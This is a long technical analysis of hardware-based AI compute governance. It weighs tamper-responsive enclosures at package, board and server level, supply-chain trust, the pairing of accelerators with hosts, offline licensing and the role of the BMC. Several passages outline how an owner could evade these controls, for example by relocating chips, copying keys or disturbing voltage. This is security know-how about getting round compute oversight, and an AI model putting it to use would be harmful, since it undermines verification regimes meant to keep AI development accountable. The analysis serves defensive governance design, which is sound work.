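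Sealing the package also doesn't help if the wrong part is already inside. Scheffler (2026) presents Occamy, a chiplet with its own HBM and a link that gives it direct access to the neighboring chiplet's memory. Designers want this access because it makes several chiplets behave like one chip. It also suggests that a substituted chiplet might reach its neighbor's memory without crossing the tamper boundary.

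Putting the guarantee processor on the main die makes substitution harder, because the same mask (the stencil that patterns the silicon) produces both, and nobody can divert accelerators before the guarantee processor is added. Putting it on a separate chiplet lets a more trusted company make it, but then someone has to confirm that every package contains a genuine one. The chip industry wants such evidence for its own reasons. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports a proposal from AMD's Prabhu Jayanna for records that prove where a device came from, how it was built and whether anyone has altered it. A rival state would still have to trust the companies that keep the records.

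### Can a rival state trust the factory?

A state that buys governed chips from a rival fears that the rival may have left itself a hidden way around the rules, and that it may have built in a way to spy on the buyer or disable its chips. An off-switch is a concrete reason for the second fear, because it is designed to let somebody else stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne also consider subtler sabotage, such as unpredictable errors that slow down AI development, which they compare to the Stuxnet operation. A state that helps design the protection could also steer the design towards an enclosure with a weakness that only its own specialists know about.

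Inspection cannot remove these fears, because fully imaging a leading-edge chip destroys it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes taking apart a random sample of chips. If a fraction f of the chips is bad and inspectors choose n of them, the chance of missing every bad one is (1 − f)ⁿ. The off-switch is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If 10,000 chips in a million are bad, f is 1%, and destroying 300 chips gives inspectors a 95% chance of picking at least one bad one. If only ten are bad, which could be enough to join two clusters, destroying 300 gives them about a 0.3% chance.

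Inspectors who pick a bad chip may also fail to recognise it. A backdoor in the design would be in every chip, so any sample would contain it. But to find it, inspectors would need a trustworthy copy of the intended design for comparison, and accelerator companies keep their designs secret.

Defences built into the chip's layout have a poor record. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) describes experiments on more than 60 layouts of three open-source hardware cores, using four malicious circuits that a factory might add. Every existing defence left the design open to attack, and some were totally ineffective. Newer defences may do better, though the cores tested were much simpler than an AI accelerator.

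*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys the threats from design through fabrication and finds that no single countermeasure is sufficient. It recommends layered protection, with the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. For governed compute, this seems to favour designs in which the Verifier has to trust only one small component. Checking a guarantee chiplet thoroughly is much more plausible than checking a whole accelerator that way, but it is worth the effort only if the guarantee still holds when the compute die is compromised.

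A suspicious state could avoid the problem by making its own chips, but few can. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry*, written for the British government, puts the cost of designing a leading-edge chip at $50–100 million and of building a factory at about $20 billion. Many states could pay for a design but would still depend on someone else's factory to make the chip.

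Cooperative production is the more realistic alternative. Ilhan and colleagues propose that neutral third parties verify manufacture, with factory data shared in ways that protect trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also consider using three processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and settle disagreements by vote. An attacker would then have to corrupt more than one supplier to falsify a result, but each additional supplier might also sabotage the accelerator.

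Another option is FPGAs, general-purpose chips whose function is set after manufacture. Their regular structure may make physical irregularities easier to spot. The parties can also load different but equivalent versions of the checking logic, which would make it hard for a factory to plant a backdoor that works against all of them.

### Putting the checker outside the chip

Off-chip mechanisms avoid much of this problem because they do not rely on the accelerator's silicon being trustworthy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps hash the traffic so that a separate verification facility can later check it against the operator's original data. A backdoor in the accelerator does not change what the taps record. *Verification for International AI Governance*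 describes a similar combination of narrow-purpose hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified. According to that paper, a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-center AI verifiable this way.

A tap that only copies and hashes traffic should be much simpler than an accelerator, so rival states have a better chance of building and inspecting it together. But if someone smuggles a thousand accelerators to an undeclared building, the taps at the old site can't monitor them, whereas an off-switch embedded in the chips would disable them once their allowance ran out. The taps also have to cover every wire, which means securing a boundary the size of the cluster. On-chip mechanisms therefore protect better against diversion, though a state that distrusts the factory would find off-chip ones easier to accept.

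The guarantee chiplet falls between the two. It is inside the package, but a company other than the compute die's maker could supply it. The Verifier would still have to trust the plant that assembles the package, or observe the assembly.

### The wait for new silicon

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering, including embedded off-switches, among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. It also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanisms, and that it would then take 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

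Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total by a different route. They guess that adding a change to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. The new generation then takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old one useless for frontier development, according to data from the research institute Epoch AI. The whole process therefore takes 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. If work started in October 2026, the process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. It will take longer if the world's stock of computing power grows more slowly than it did when they wrote, because older chips will stay useful for longer. Their target for deployment was 2027, but redesigned chips would have missed that date even if work had started in April 2025.

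Reusing processors already on the die would be faster. Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small cores based on the open RISC-V instruction set. Some of them run the GPU System Processor, which has access to the whole chip, including the memory controllers. New firmware could let these cores take on some of a guarantee processor's duties without any new silicon, and the signals they depend on would stay on the die. But the cores are part of a proprietary chip, so outside auditors would struggle to confirm what the firmware does. The manufacturer also has to sign the firmware, so a state that distrusts the manufacturer would have no more reason to trust the chip than before.

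## What does enclosing the whole board add?

A manufacturer can fit a casing around the whole board of an existing accelerator, without waiting for new silicon. Petrie and colleagues chose this scale for the tamper-responsive casing in their 2024 design. As a quicker compromise, they suggested making existing H100s tamper-evident and updating the firmware of the processors already on them. A board-level casing also encloses parts that the owner could otherwise reach with ordinary workshop tools. But far more heat, power and data have to pass through it than through the casing of a cryptographic coprocessor.

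### From the package to the edge of the board

The most valuable addition is probably the voltage regulators, which convert the board's incoming power to the roughly one volt that the die needs. With the regulators inside, if an owner tries to disrupt signature checks by disturbing the board's power input, the disturbance has to pass through circuits that smooth the supply, and a sensor next to them can detect the attempt. A chip with its own voltage detectors benefits less.

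Firmware is usually stored on a separate flash chip. The accelerator can already reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, but an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature. The standard remedy, which Petrie and Aarne describe, is rollback protection, in which the device compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and won't run anything older. If that value is stored in flash on the board, the tamper boundary has to include the board, as it does for a usage count stored there.

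The clock matters for rules that depend on dates. A clock that keeps time through a power cut needs a battery, which is much easier to fit on a board than in a package.

How much memory a board boundary adds depends on the product. The leading accelerators keep their working memory in the package as HBM, so a board boundary adds little memory. Cheaper accelerators, such as Nvidia's L40S, have no HBM and hold the model in ordinary memory chips around the package, so a package boundary would leave the model's weights exposed on the board. A board boundary also encloses the short copper traces between the parts on the board, so signals between them no longer need encryption.

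The board also has room for a separate guarantee processor, which Petrie and colleagues preferred to a block inside a proprietary accelerator because outsiders can audit it more easily. The manufacturer could cryptographically pair each accelerator with its own guarantee processor, so that the accelerator works only with that processor. Chips diverted before assembly would then be useless.

### Cards, modules and combined boards

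"The board" can mean three different things. A plug-in card, such as the PCIe version of the H100, carries one package with its regulators and firmware storage. It draws up to 350 watts, and few connections would cross its enclosure: the slot, a power cable and an optional bridge to a neighbouring card. This makes it the easiest of the three to enclose, but developers train few of the largest models on such cards because the links between them are slow.

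A socketed module, such as the SXM version of the H100, is a small board that plugs into a larger baseboard. The baseboard typically holds eight modules and the switches that connect them. If a designer encloses each module separately, the fast links between modules cross the boundary through the connectors underneath. Enclosing the whole baseboard keeps those links inside, which could help enforce a limit of eight accelerators per cluster. The PCIe connections would still cross the boundary, and the host CPUs would still be outside it.

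A combined board, such as the GB200's, holds two accelerators, the host CPU and the CPU's memory. Of the three kinds of board, only this one holds everything that workload attestation needs. But its accelerators alone give off 2,400 watts of heat, and an attacker who opens the casing reaches both accelerators and the CPU.

### Hardware security modules as a precedent

The closest existing product is the hardware security module (HSM), a cryptographic coprocessor that erases its keys if someone opens its casing. IBM's 4770, an HSM on a plug-in card, has several chips inside a "tamper responding hardware boundary", according to *Certificate #4558* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency. Engineers have therefore already protected a board this way, although it runs much cooler than an AI board.

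NIST certifies such devices under FIPS 140, a standard with four levels. SecureW2's vendor guide, *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, summarises level 4 as full hardening with protection against environmental attacks, such as abnormal temperatures or voltages. An HSM at this level has to detect a break-in attempt from any side and erase its keys at once.

Few products have reached level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, all from IBM and Private Machines. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of certificates from the test laboratory atsec, has only two level 4 entries since the start of 2023, for IBM's 4769 and 4770.

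Current level 4 certifications are harder to establish. Petrie and colleagues described the IBM and Private Machines devices as certified under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard. But NIST's certificate for the IBM 4770 is under the older FIPS 140-2 and had a sunset date of 21 September 2026. From that date, all FIPS 140-2 certificates are historical only, and US government purchases require FIPS 140-3. NIST's *Certificate #3164*, for the older IBM 4767, had already expired.

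A replacement may be on its way, but the public records don't show one. The autumn 2026 version of NIST's *IUT List*, which covers products in laboratory testing, includes no coprocessor from IBM or Private Machines, but one could already have left the list, because products are removed once the laboratory submits its report. Utimaco's recent certificate under the new standard, announced in *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*, is for level 3. It is therefore unclear whether any product holds a current level 4 certificate. An expired certificate doesn't make the hardware weaker, but it leaves designers without an obvious current example to copy.

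Even a current certificate would be weak evidence about an accelerator board. Petrie and colleagues list three differences from a coprocessor:

- An accelerator gives off much more heat.
- Its data connections may be more numerous or more delicate, and each one needs a gap in the protective casing.
- It can reach high temperatures, which may upset the calibration of the tamper sensors. A casing that treats unusual heat as an attack would have to tell an attacker from a heavy workload.

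The manufacturers of the certified products have also published few details about them. Nobody has publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices, although researchers did break an older IBM coprocessor. Petrie and Aarne suspect that the manufacturers keep their physical defences secret because secrecy is part of the protection. A bank that trusts IBM may accept this, but a state that has to rely on a rival's chips would want to inspect the design. A defence that depends on secrecy might no longer work after that inspection.

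### Disabling the accelerator

Erasing the keys is enough for an HSM, but enforcing rules on an overt adversary also requires disabling the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this with large capacitors on the board that charge during normal operation and, when a sensor detects tampering, discharge into critical parts of the chip at a damaging voltage. The circuits are relatively simple and leave the main die unchanged. Fuses spread throughout the die might be more thorough, but engineers would have to design them into the chip from the start.

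*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, described an effort to find a cheap way to physically destroy a GPU when someone tampers with it, instead of only erasing its keys. The speaker concluded that the method was effective and suitable for immediate deployment.

The results are less conclusive. In three of the eight trials the chip survived or the outcome was unclear. The set-up also changed from trial to trial, so the success rate of any one version is unknown. The test GPU was an Nvidia P100, a model from 2016 that is much smaller than today's packages. The speaker left the connection to tamper sensors for future work, so the trials don't show whether a complete system would react in time or how often it would go off by mistake. A false alarm on a GB200 board could destroy two accelerators. Safety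 and transport rules would also make it harder to install such devices by the thousand.

### Two ways to get the heat out

Most liquid-cooled accelerators have a cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it, pressed against the package. Petrie and Aarne describe one layout in which the tamper boundary passes between the chip and the cold plate, and another in which it goes around both.

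If the boundary passes between them, all the chip's heat has to flow through the protective layer. The temperature difference across a layer is

ΔT = qL / (kA),

where q is the heat flow, L the thickness, k the material's thermal conductivity and A the area. Petrie and colleagues worked through an example with 700 watts, a die of 820 square millimetres and a copper wall 2 centimetres thick. The difference came to about 42°C, so with the outside at 20°C the die would be at 62°C.

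Accelerators now produce more heat. Petrie and Aarne give 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200, and its successor, Blackwell Ultra, can draw 1,400. Both packages contain two large dies, which spread the heat over about twice the area. If each die is about as large as the one in the example, Blackwell Ultra produces the same 700 watts per die and the copper wall causes the same 42°C difference. The higher wattage alone does not rule out this layout. But warmer coolant would be a problem, because the die would reach about 82°C if the outside of the wall were at 40°C. These figures ignore the imperfect contact between layers.

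The choice of material matters more than the wattage. A millimetre of copper would add only about 2°C, but a plain copper sheet cannot detect a break-in. A sensing layer needs separate, electrically insulated conductors, and most good electrical insulators conduct heat badly. At the same heat flow, a tenth of a millimetre of ordinary plastic, with a conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree, would add nearly 300°C. The insulation would probably have to be a ceramic or another material that conducts heat well. If engineers can make such a layer, technicians could repair the cooling system without opening the boundary, although removing a cold plate might disturb the sensors beneath it.

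If the boundary encloses both the chip and the cold plate, the protective material no longer has to touch the chip, but coolant has to pass in and out through the boundary. Carrying away 1,200 watts with a 10°C rise in coolant temperature takes about 1.7 litres of water a minute, or roughly 6,000 litres of air. Blackwell Ultra needs about a sixth more of either.

For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metallised foam that lets air through but gives no straight line of sight into the casing. Radio measurements would detect changes in the foam's shape. Pushing thousands of litres of air a minute through it would require powerful fans, so the foam seems better suited to a 350-watt card than to the newest accelerators.

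With liquid cooling, the pipes can pass through the casing, perhaps with a similar protective layer inside them. Alternatively, coolant can circulate in a closed loop inside the casing and pass its heat through a heat exchanger in the wall to a second loop outside, so that no pipe leads from the outside to the chip. But the exchanger adds another temperature difference, and the inner loop probably needs a pump that nobody can repair without breaking the seal.

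Enclosing the board also traps heat from the other components. If the regulators are 90% efficient, delivering 1,200 watts to the package releases about 130 more watts of heat inside the casing. In many servers, fans cool these parts even when liquid cools the accelerator. A sealed board would need a way to carry that heat to the coolant.

Petrie and colleagues thought in 2024 that secure enclosures could probably handle the heat, but said specific designs still needed thermal calculations. The case for either layout is therefore based on engineering judgement and rough arithmetic.

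### When the board is the better boundary

For accelerators already in use, a board casing is the more practical choice. Their owners can't add voltage detectors or secure storage to a finished die, but a casing can protect the regulators and flash chips the die depends on. A casing also suits agreements between states that distrust the chip's manufacturer, because another company can supply the guarantee processor. Both advantages depend on someone watching the accelerators until the casing is closed, whereas a package boundary can be in place much earlier in the supply chain.

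How many owners accept a board enclosure may depend on its cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would pay an extra 1–2% for all the governance hardware in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. A casing with its own sensors, cooling and guarantee processor has to fit within that budget.

Enclosing the whole board is often harder to justify for a redesigned accelerator. If the chip enforces a usage licence on the die, detects abnormal voltages and stores its own records, a board boundary adds little beyond keeping tools away from the package. It also creates a larger surface to protect, with more connectors and coolant seals. If a cheap regulator fails, an expensive accelerator could have to be scrapped because nobody is allowed to open the casing.

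Enclosing the board is not enough for some rules. Enclosing a plug-in card or a socketed module leaves out the host CPU, which workload attestation depends on. Enclosing each board separately leaves any unencrypted traffic between boards exposed.

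## Can an accelerator be tied to its server so that it stops working elsewhere?

An owner can break some rules by moving the hardware without opening it, because an ordinary accelerator works the same way wherever someone plugs it in. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

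A meter or licence check on the die moves with the chip, but rules that depend on the chip's surroundings are at risk. The host CPU in an undeclared server need not run any checking software, and nobody limits how many accelerators work together in an undeclared cluster. Chips that have left their declared server are also hard to find again. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

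The threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes an operator who detaches an accelerator and attaches it elsewhere. A reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory, which protects the previous customer's data, but the accelerator can then work normally for its next host. A governance scheme needs the accelerator to stop working after it is moved, or at least needs the Verifier to find out about the move.

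The five methods below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, although they work against different kinds of move. For example, tying an accelerator to its host does not help if someone moves the whole server.

### A list of device identities

The Verifier can record each accelerator's identity and the server it belongs in. On recent Nvidia accelerators, this identity is hard to fake because it is based on a fused key and a chain of certificates that goes back to the manufacturer. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks up to eight Nvidia accelerators in one request and returns a separate identifier for each.

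A valid reply proves that a genuine device is running somewhere. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the manufacturer's attestation does not show where the machine is. Inspectors therefore have to visit, at times the owner cannot predict. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises a US bill on chip location for allowing "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move hardware beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the practical point also applies to an inventory, because the owner could bring the missing chips back for the count.

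This method relies on the manufacturer's certificates, the accuracy of the list and the inspectors. It never stops an accelerator from working. The manufacturer could revoke a missing device's certificate, but an owner who doesn't care about attestation can keep using the device.

When an accelerator is replaced, the Verifier changes one entry on the list and has to establish what happened to the old accelerator. Otherwise, someone could easily get a working accelerator off the list by reporting it as broken.

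### Attestation between accelerator and host

In most current checks, the host verifies the accelerator. In the H100 system that Gu and colleagues reconstruct, software in a protected virtual machine on the host checks the accelerator's certificates and compares the 64 measurement records in its attestation report with the manufacturer's reference values. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads across many machines, anchors trust in the accelerator in the CPU.

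An accelerator can be tied to its server only if it checks the host as well. It could send a challenge at start-up and work only if the host signed it with the right key. If the accelerator accepts any genuine host, it will also work in an undeclared server of the same type. It must therefore store the public key of one particular host where the owner cannot rewrite it.

The accelerator's and server's attestations also have to refer to each other. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that an operator could present an Nvidia attestation from one computer for work running unprotected on another. This was possible because nothing bound the GPU's report to a particular protected host (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

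Valid reports from a CPU and an accelerator do not prove that the two are in the same machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the accelerator's report inside the CPU's signed statement, so that the Verifier receives a single proof. This helps only while the CPU's key is secret, because anyone with that key could sign a statement containing a report from an accelerator in another building. In a stronger design, the accelerator would also sign the host's identity and the key for their shared encrypted session, and the Verifier would accept only results sent through that session. Even then, an owner who extracted the host's key could move it elsewhere with the accelerator, so the tamper boundary has to protect both devices' keys.

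The vendors do not plan to solve this problem for governance. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that physical attacks of this kind remain outside the scope of Intel's protections. AMD also considers them out of scope and plans no mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, combined with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk. This assurance may satisfy a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company's guards, but not a Verifier who is checking that company.

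Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying the machine's location, or accepting only CPUs known to be in secure places. Both add evidence that attestation does not provide. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* similarly distinguishes proof of what software is running from a verifiable statement about who has custody of the hardware.

A replacement accelerator works immediately if the rule requires only that both devices be genuine, but if the rule names a particular pair, someone whom the accelerator's firmware trusts has to authorise the new pairing. Repairs can also look like tampering. On some Hopper accelerators, NVIDIA fixes memory faults by permanently switching off the faulty channel. This changes the measurements in the attestation report, so older drivers reported a mismatch until the owner updated them.

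### Withholding keys or firmware

A failed check has to have consequences. One option is a release service that holds something the machine needs and provides it only to a known pairing of accelerator and server. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* applies this idea to software. Its design keeps each protected virtual machine on an encrypted disk, records the internet address from which the machine first attested, and requires the machine to attest again about every 72 minutes. The paper claims only that this makes moving the virtual machine significantly more difficult. An internet address identifies a network connection, so the owner might be able to move the virtual machine and route its traffic through the old connection.

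This arrangement stops the software from running elsewhere, but the accelerator can still run other software there. A governance scheme would have to withhold something the accelerator needs to run, and firmware is a plausible candidate. Gu and colleagues report that the host's driver supplies the signed firmware when an H100 starts in confidential mode. The owner of a moved accelerator can therefore supply that firmware again. A governed version could encrypt the firmware separately for each accelerator, release the key only to the registered pairing of accelerator and server, and erase the key whenever the power goes off.

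The Verifier would have to trust the release service and the accelerator's security processor, and the owner would have to trust the service to stay available. Intel warns that its attestation service returns no result when the Nvidia service it relies on is down. If a rival state ran the release service, it might cause an outage deliberately.

After replacing an accelerator, a data center must register the new pairing before the server can return to service. It could register its spares in advance, but each spare would then be approved for several servers, which weakens its tie to any one of them.

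### Timing the reply

Pairing cannot reveal that someone has moved the entire server, but the timed challenges used for proof of location can. If a reply takes time t, after subtracting the device's own processing time, the device can be no farther away than

d = vt / 2,

where v is the speed of the signal. At the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 kilometres per second, a reply after one millisecond puts the device within 100 kilometres. The safer assumption, the speed of light in a vacuum, raises the limit to 150 kilometres. This may be enough to establish the country, but not the building.

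Tying an accelerator to a particular rack requires a nearby challenger and much finer timing. One metre of cable adds about 10 nanoseconds to the round trip, so an uncertainty of one microsecond in the device's processing time would make the distance estimate uncertain by about 100 metres. Producing a digital signature usually takes much longer than a microsecond. The device would therefore need to prepare secret response bits in advance, reply with them immediately, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

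The Verifier has to trust that the signing key exists only in the accelerator. An owner who copied the key could move the accelerator and have another device answer from the declared address. A local challenger must also stay where the Verifier put it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* proposes identifying an accelerator by small differences in its memory timing, which avoids relying on the manufacturer's key, and adds a check on its network location.

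People disagree about whether chipmakers can deploy location checks widely. The US Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). A published test would be better evidence than either statement.

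A late reply alerts the Verifier but does not stop the chip, unless the chip's next key or licence depends on a timely reply. Replacing an accelerator is simple because the challenger stays in place and the Verifier only has to register the new accelerator's key.

### A casing that reacts to removal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that verify their surroundings and lock themselves if someone tampers with them, but acknowledges that this would not be perfectly secure. A casing could apply the same idea mechanically. If someone lifted the accelerator out of its mounting, a sensor would trigger the erasure of a key that the accelerator needs to start.

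This method acts immediately and needs no outside connection. However, the sensor needs a battery to work while the server is unplugged, and a casing fixed only to the server cannot detect that the server has been moved. Detecting that would require a mounting that includes the rack or the floor.

Permanently destroying the chip when someone removes the accelerator seems excessive, because technicians often have good reasons to remove one, whereas drilling into a package rarely has an innocent explanation. Erasing a replaceable key would stop the accelerator but let the Verifier restore it after an inspection. Technicians would also need a service mode that suspends the sensor, and anyone who stole the credentials for that mode could remove accelerators without triggering it. The Verifier therefore has to trust whoever controls the service mode, as well as the sensor and battery.

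### Licensing the chip instead

With offline licensing, the owner can move an accelerator, but it soon stops working without a fresh licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of the usage licence that needs only new firmware. Each licence specifies one device ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The accelerator permanently records the number of each licence it uses and afterwards accepts only higher numbers.

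Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The accelerator needs no internet connection; the owner can collect the device IDs and email them to the regulator.

In this version, the accelerator loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off. Petrie treats this as an inconvenience, but it also helps against relocation. Moving an accelerator normally means unplugging it, so it would arrive with only the unused licences its owner had saved. Before issuing more licences, the regulator could limit stockpiling by demanding signed evidence that the accelerator had used its earlier ones.

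Licensing does not reveal a move, because an owner can request licences for a declared site and carry them to an undeclared one. Petrie relies on random inspections, after which the regulator would stop licensing any missing chips. Unauthorised use could therefore last until inspectors notice that a chip is missing and its remaining licences then run out. If unannounced inspections are never more than 90 days apart and the owner holds 30 days of licences, a moved accelerator could run for up to 120 days.

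Shorter licences reduce that period but use up the chip's permanent storage faster. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years with weekly licences and more than eight with monthly ones. Requesting a new licence at every start-up, as the embedded off-switches do, avoids the limit but makes every restart depend on the regulator.

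The main attraction of licensing is that it could be deployed quickly. In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year through a firmware update. Judging by Nvidia's documentation, the H100 appears to have the necessary security features, although it is unclear how much secure storage is free. An owner planning to divert chips would have no reason to install the update, so Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. The design also remains vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip, so it still needs a tamper boundary, though one that can move with the accelerator.

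### Replacing one accelerator out of eight

Suppose one of a server's eight accelerators fails and a technician replaces it with a new one, keeping the same host. The table shows what would happen under each scheme, as inferred from the designs above.

| Scheme | Before the new accelerator can work | If the old accelerator still works |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Nothing; the Verifier updates the list afterwards | It runs anywhere |
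| Attestation, any genuine host | The new accelerator and host check each other | It runs in any genuine host |
| Attestation, fixed pair | A trusted party authorises the new pairing | It runs only with its old host |
| Key or firmware release | The service registers the new pairing and cancels the old one | It cannot start |
| Timed challenge | Nothing, unless its licence depends on the check; the Verifier registers its key | It runs anywhere, unless its licence depends on the check |
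| Reactive casing | The technician uses the service mode, then re-arms the casing with a new key | It cannot start once the key is gone |
| Offline licence | The regulator issues a licence for the new device ID | It runs until its saved licences are used up |

The other seven accelerators could keep their identities, pairings and licences throughout, although the technician may have to shut the server down. But if all eight share a reactive casing, a mistake in the service procedure could erase all their keys.

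Automated checks might miss the replacement. Intel's service returns one overall pass or fail for the accelerators in a request, along with separate details for each. A genuine replacement would pass, so the Verifier has to compare the eight identifiers with its own list. It should also ask for the old accelerator, or for proof that it was destroyed, because the owner may have reported a working unit as broken.

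Replacing the host causes more disruption under some schemes. If each accelerator accepts only one host, a new CPU breaks all eight pairings, and none of the accelerators can work until someone authorises new pairings. The change would not affect offline licences, since they name the accelerators and not the host.

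## What must a server-level boundary contain?

Moving the tamper boundary from the board to the server adds the BMC, the drives, the network cards and, in most machines, the host CPU and its memory. The main reason to enclose all this is workload attestation, which on today's accelerators depends on the host CPU.

The table shows what an attacker could do by controlling each part of a server. The entries are inferences from published designs and ordinary server practice, not test results.

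| Part | What it could do to the accelerator | Who usually updates it | Does the Verifier have to trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host CPU and memory | Send it code and data, and read the results | Chipmaker, server maker, and whoever runs the operating system | Yes for workload attestation, otherwise no |
| BMC | Restart it, offer it new firmware, sometimes change its power settings | Server maker or operator | No, if the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware and abnormal voltages |
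| Firmware storage | Supply altered or outdated start-up code | Anyone who controls the BMC or host | No, if the accelerator checks signatures and version numbers; yes if it holds a usage count |
| Network card or data processing unit | Copy, delay or redirect traffic; sometimes read the accelerator's memory | Card maker, and often the operator | No, if the accelerator encrypts its traffic and blocks direct memory access |
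| Internal switches | Copy or alter traffic between accelerators | Chipmaker; the host configures them | Only if the traffic is unencrypted |
| Local drives | Return altered or old models, data and records | Drive maker; the operator writes the contents | No, if encryption and hashes cover the contents |
| Power supplies | Cut or disturb its power | Their maker | No, if something inside the boundary detects disturbances |

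### The host CPU and its memory

According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an Nvidia accelerator's confidential computing requires a CPU with its own version, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, which isolates a virtual machine from the system's administrators, attached devices and the hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines). Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) explain in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* that the CPU matters because the driver and other software on a GPU's host keep full control of what the GPU executes, so a compromised host could substitute a different program.

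The host's memory is usually on separate modules, connected to the CPU by wires on the motherboard. Most CPU protections encrypt the traffic on these wires in case an attacker taps them. KU Leuven's bypass suggests that encryption is not enough against an owner who can reach the motherboard. A casing around the server would keep the owner away from the memory wires, which is probably its greatest benefit.

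The boundary would not protect against software flaws. Petrie and Aarne point out that security is only one of several competing priorities in designing a fast CPU, and that researchers sometimes find serious flaws that can be exploited without physical access. Many Intel CPUs also contain the Management Engine, a separate processor that runs closed, deliberately obscured code. A Verifier who relies on the host CPU has to trust all of this.

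### Network cards, switches and power

Some network cards can read an accelerator's HBM directly. The Verifier cannot assume that a particular card is present, because operators can replace it with another company's card, as Amazon does in its NVL72 systems. The card can stay outside the boundary if the accelerator encrypts its traffic and blocks direct reads. Because the card sits on the data path, it could also serve as a checkpoint, but only if the owner does not control it.

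Newer servers often have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own small computer. NVIDIA claims that the DPU in a Vera Rubin NVL72 tray controls all network traffic entering and leaving it. The DPU configures the other network cards over dedicated connections, without involving the host CPU, and the cloud company programs the DPU through a separate management port. The DPU can also supply the server's storage.

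This arrangement prevents a customer from changing the network settings. In a governance scheme, however, the cloud company may be the Prover, and the DPU gives the company more control over what reaches the host. A designer who seals such a server has to account for the DPU's management port as well as the BMC's.

Enclosing a server's switches within the boundary matters less if the accelerators encrypt what they send. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the HGX B200 and B300 systems can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight accelerators. NVLink traffic on an H100 server is unencrypted, so the boundary must contain the switches.

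Power supplies are sometimes outside the server. In an NVL72 they are on separate shelves of the rack, so a boundary around one tray excludes them. Excluding them is acceptable if circuits inside the tray detect disturbances in the power input.

### Why the BMC is a hard case

A BMC can switch a server on and off, monitor it, update it and choose what it boots from. On some servers it can also change the settings of the voltage regulators. It keeps working after the main operating system has crashed, so technicians can fix many faults remotely.

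Cloud companies are therefore reluctant to give up the BMC. Lambda, which rents out AI servers, describes a service that gives customers direct access to the CPU, memory, accelerators and disks, with no hypervisor in between. Lambda keeps the BMC, which it uses to monitor the hardware, control the start-up sequence and carry out repairs.

Sealing the BMC inside the casing does little to restrict it. The owner of a governed server is its legitimate administrator, and can log in and command the BMC through the management cable without touching the casing. If the BMC is outside, the owner can also modify or replace it. Either way, the accelerator has to withstand anything the BMC can do. Signature checks and rollback protection secure the firmware. Voltage is harder to protect, because a BMC that can adjust a regulator could disturb the accelerator's supply from inside the sealed server. The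 regulators need limits that no command can change, or the accelerator needs its own voltage detectors.

The Verifier may also have poorer evidence about the BMC than about the accelerator. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a checklist for recording how a confidential-computing system is set up. The operator finds the accelerator's firmware version by querying the device. For the BMC's firmware, the checklist refers to the bill of materials, with a validation report from the server's maker or integrator as evidence. A bill of materials records what the supplier delivered, so it would not reveal firmware changes the owner made afterward. The usual attestation might also miss a later change, because NVIDIA describes the check as typically happening once, at start-up.

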